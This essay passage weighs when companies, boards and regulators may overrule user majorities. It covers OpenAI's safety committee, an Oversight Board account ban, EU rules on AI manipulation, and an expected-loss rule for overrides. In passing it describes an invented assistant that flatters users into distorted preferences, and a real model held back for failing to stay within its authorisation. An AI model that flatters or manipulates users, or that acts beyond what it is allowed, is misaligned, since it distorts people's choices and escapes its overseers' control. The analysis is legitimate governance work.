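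OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. In an October 2025 agreement with Delaware's attorney general, OpenAI accepted that the committee could halt a release even if the company's usual risk thresholds allowed it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also gives the committee a role in overseeing decisions about whether a model is safe enough for wider use.

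In September 2026 OpenAI held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, but the company said it fell short of the standard for staying within its authorisation. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* both quote the company's head of safety systems but don't mention the committee. The reports don't show whether the committee forced the decision, approved it or heard about it afterwards, so the case is weak evidence of how independent the committee is.

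### An account ban, step by step

In June 2026 the Oversight Board ruled for the first time on whether Meta could permanently close a user's account. Particle News' *Oversight Board upholds Instagram ban and calls out failures* (2026) gives most of the details.

1. An Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers posted visual threats against a female journalist, and Meta was slow to remove them.
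2. In 2025 Meta disabled the account permanently.
3. The Board took the case and invited comments from the public. It received more than 750. The digital rights group SMEX (2026) complained that Meta's rules didn't make clear when it may disable an account, and that users should be able to appeal any action against their content or accounts.
4. On 4 June the Board upheld the ban.
5. It also criticised Meta for leaving the journalist at risk, for unclear and inconsistent rules, and for having no temporary suspensions on Instagram. It recommended clearer thresholds for permanent bans, a page where users can see their violations and appeal, disclosure of the part that automation plays, and more human review.

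The Board clearly overruled the account's owner at a time when many other people were complaining about lost accounts. It is less clear whether the Board went against public opinion, because the 750 commenters were self-selected and many may have objected to Meta's procedure without wanting this account back.

The ban protected someone else from threats, so it isn't a precedent for protecting users' own later choices, but the Board's method is still useful. As SMEX describes the decision, the Board agreed with the ban but mostly emphasized transparency, due process and appeals. Similarly, the invented company's users could be right that the company had ignored them, even if they were wrong that the panel should be removed. The ruling also shows the limits of the Board's power, because the only part that bound Meta was the part Meta already agreed with.

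### A ban that doesn't depend on what users want

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act is an override written into law. It bans certain AI practices however popular they are, and has applied since February 2025. A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban on manipulation applies only if all of these conditions hold:

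- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially.
- They do this by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision.
- People take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others.

A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Users can't waive either ban. The European Parliament's June 2023 draft, quoted in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman, 2023), made an exception for approved therapy with specific informed consent. The final article has no such exception, although the Act's preamble exempts lawful medical treatment.

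This approach is easier to defend than most overrides because it targets a technique and leaves people free to want whatever they like. A regulator doesn't have to decide which of their wishes are genuine, but must estimate what people would have decided without the technique, which is often difficult.

The ban probably wouldn't cover the invented assistant's flattery. Nobody at the company set out to manipulate users, and growing impatience with opposing views isn't obviously a harmful decision. The case for applying the ban would be stronger if the assistant had flattered a user into putting her savings into a hopeless business.

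Franklin and colleagues think the law should protect people's preferences as well as their behaviour. An AI system that learns what people like changes what it shows them, which changes what they do and, in turn, what they like. If it changes someone's preferences now and she causes harm by acting on them years later, the harm may not be traced back to the system. They would therefore ban AI systems that purposefully and materially distort people's preferences. They were writing about the draft law, but the final text still refers to behaviour.

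Their proposal would let a regulator act before the harm occurs, but without evidence of harmful behaviour, the regulator would need another way to tell distortion from ordinary influences such as advertising and teaching. Franklin and colleagues offer part of an answer by asking whether the system has an incentive to change people, whether it does so intentionally, and whether those people are unaware of how it changes them. They judge intent by behaviour, treating an outcome as intended if the system had other options, could recognise the outcome, predicted that its action would lead to it, and stood to gain. An assistant trained on ratings could meet that test even if no employee intended the outcome.

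They also accept that influence can be manipulative without being hidden, since people often recognise a guilt trip and give in anyway. A cautious reform would also bar a system from distorting preferences, but keep the requirement of significant harm.

### Choosing between two errors

An overseer rarely knows for certain whether distortion has produced a majority, so it can make two kinds of mistake. Let *p* be the probability of distortion, Lo the loss from a wrongful override and Ld the loss from wrongful deference. Then

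expected loss from overriding = (1 − *p*) × Lo

expected loss from deferring = *p* × Ld.

Overriding has the lower expected loss if

*p* > Lo / (Lo + Ld).

Suppose wrongly keeping the panel would do 1 unit of harm and wrongly removing it would do 4. The company should then keep it if the probability of distortion is above 1/5, or 20 per cent. If the company keeps the panel for only three months and then lets users decide, wrongly keeping it might do 0.25 units of harm. The threshold would then fall to 0.25/4.25, or about 6 per cent.

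This is a good argument for temporary overrides, but an overseer could easily abuse it. If it acted whenever the probability was just over 6 per cent, it would be wrong about 94 times in 100. The override must also actually end. If there is an even chance that the company will quietly make it permanent, the expected value of Lo is 0.625 and the threshold is about 14 per cent. Deference may be reversible too. If users could easily bring the panel back next year, Ld might fall from 4 to 1, which would raise the threshold for a three-month override back to 20 per cent.

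The rule counts a correct override as costing nothing, although people may have a complaint about being overruled even when the overseer was right about the distortion. Let W stand for that wrong. Overriding then costs W in every case, and the threshold becomes

(Lo + W) / (Lo + Ld).

If W is 1, the original threshold rises from 20 to 40 per cent, and the threshold for the three-month override rises from 6 to about 29 per cent. If W is at least as large as Ld, the overseer should never override. Nobody can measure W precisely, but an overseer that leaves it out effectively treats it as zero.

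The overseer's own bias affects *p*. Suppose distortion has produced one in ten apparent majorities. Independent researchers detect it in 90 per cent of the cases where it is present and wrongly report it in 10 per cent of the others. In 100 cases, they will report it correctly 9 times and wrongly 9 times, so when they report distortion, the probability that it is present is 50 per cent. The company's staff detect distortion just as often when it is present, but they want to keep the panel and wrongly report distortion in 60 per cent of the other cases. They will make 9 correct reports and 54 wrong ones, so when they report distortion, the probability is only about 14 per cent. If the threshold for an override is 20 per cent, the company should act on the researchers' report but not on its staff's. If the threshold is 6 per cent, the initial probability of 10 per cent would justify an override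 before anyone had looked for evidence.

Finally, *p* must be the probability both that distortion changed the result and that the override would help. As in the trial imagined earlier, flattery can change many answers without changing which side wins. The rule also assumes the company must choose now. If a month's trial would settle the question, waiting may be better than either choice.

### The case for and against each safeguard

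Published reasons let people check an override and hold the overseer to the same principle later. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* observes that a judge's reasons help later decision-makers apply the case as a precedent. If the company keeps the panel because flattery distorted a vote, users can cite that reason the next time flattery produces a vote the company likes. But a published reason may not be the real one. OpenAI's announcement about GPT-4o, for example, didn't give the safety reason that officials reportedly gave in private. The company can temporarily withhold details that could help people evade a safeguard, but it should still publish its main reason, since developers already expect their models to be open about refusing a task.

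The company also needs independent evidence, because its own findings may be biased. But outside researchers take time, may depend on the company for data or money, and might have to read users' private conversations. A sensible arrangement would let the researchers design the study and let users choose whether to share their conversations. In an emergency, the company could act at once and have an outsider review the decision within weeks.

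Requiring the least restrictive means protects users from a ban when an off switch would be enough. The main objection is that mild measures sometimes fail, and trying each in turn gives the harm time to grow. Whether a measure is mild also depends on whose position one considers. An off switch places little burden on users, but it doesn't help people harmed by false rumours. The overseer should therefore have to explain why milder measures would probably fail, but should not have to try them all first.

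An expiry date makes the overseer argue its case again, and an override that will end is easier to accept. In 2021 the Oversight Board objected to Facebook's indefinite suspension of Donald Trump and told the company to set a definite penalty. Facebook chose two years. An end date also fits Kirshner's view that those who restrict people should aim to bring them back into ordinary politics. But a company that finds a protection expensive can wait for it to lapse. Measures that give users control, such as the right to take their data elsewhere, shouldn't expire. Only overrides should need renewing, because they take control away from users.

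Appeals work best when the overseer made a mistake about a particular person, such as an adult whom an age check classified as a child. They work less well against a general policy, because a million users might make the same argument about it. Appeals also favour people who write well and have time. Users should be able to ask for an individual exemption, and some of them should be able to challenge the whole policy on everyone's behalf. Neither the person who made the decision nor that person's subordinates should hear the challenge.

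A repeat vote lets users confirm what they want after seeing the evidence, but the overseer may keep asking until it gets the answer it prefers. Ireland's voters rejected the EU's Lisbon Treaty in 2008 and approved it in 2009. Supporters of the second vote pointed out that Ireland had won guarantees in the meantime, while critics thought the government had refused to accept a no. The company could avoid most of this suspicion by promising, before the override begins, to hold one more vote on a fixed date and follow the result. If the flattery continues until then, though, the second vote may be no more reliable than the first.

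Compensation makes the overseer bear some of the cost of an override, which should make it more careful. Compensation can be owed even when the override is justified, as when governments pay owners whose land they take for a road. Critics might object that a rich company could then buy the right to overrule anyone, and that money is a poor substitute for a companion or a working routine. Small payments to millions of people would also be expensive to administer. Refunds, long notice and help moving to another service would be more useful to most people, and the company should offer them mainly to those who had relied on what it removed.

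### When commercial interest looks like protection

Suppose the invented company stops users from exporting their data. It says that rival assistants flatter people even more, so users who switch will find it harder to judge well later. This resembles the engineers' argument for the panel, and the company may believe it. But the ban also keeps customers from leaving, and a warning before each export would protect them nearly as well.

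An outsider could ask whether the company would do the same if a rival earned the profit, and whether it shows as much concern for later choices when protecting them costs it money. If it says it blocks exports to protect people from sycophantic rivals but leaves its own assistant's flattery alone, protection is unlikely to be the real reason. The company should also leave its own lost revenue, such as lost subscriptions, out of Ld in the error rule. Otherwise, the threshold for blocking exports would fall just because blocking them was profitable.

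An override is more credible when it costs the company money. Keeping the panel reduces the time people spend with the assistant, and holding back GPT-6.1 Astra presumably cost OpenAI sales. But a company may also accept such losses to avoid lawsuits, bad publicity or new laws, so they don't prove good motives. Beaumont notes that OpenAI announced the delay a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when technology companies were under pressure over how people could abuse their models.

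Deferring to a majority can be self-serving too. If the invented company removes the panel, it can say it respects its users' wishes while it earns more from longer sessions. An overseer's financial interest therefore needs the same scrutiny whether the overseer gives in to a majority or overrules one.

Insulating a company's leaders from investors is one way to reduce the pressure. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), Anthropic justifies its founders' voting power in its filing by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The company may need some insulation, since it will probably spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). But this voting power protects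 the mission only if the founders stay committed to it, and it makes them harder to remove if they don't. The Standard also reports that Anthropic is using an exemption from stock exchange rules to put its president, who is the chief executive's sister, on the committee that nominates directors.

Investors sometimes support protection. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who had tried to raise them. A non-profit overseer can still have a financial conflict of interest. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring gave its Foundation a stake of about 26 per cent in the company, so the board whose committee can halt a release also looks after an asset that a successful release would make more valuable.

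The invented company could make its conflicts of interest easier to see, though no structure removes such conflicts entirely. Before deciding about the panel, it could publish how much it expects to earn with and without the panel. It could also keep anyone whose bonus depends on usage out of the decision.
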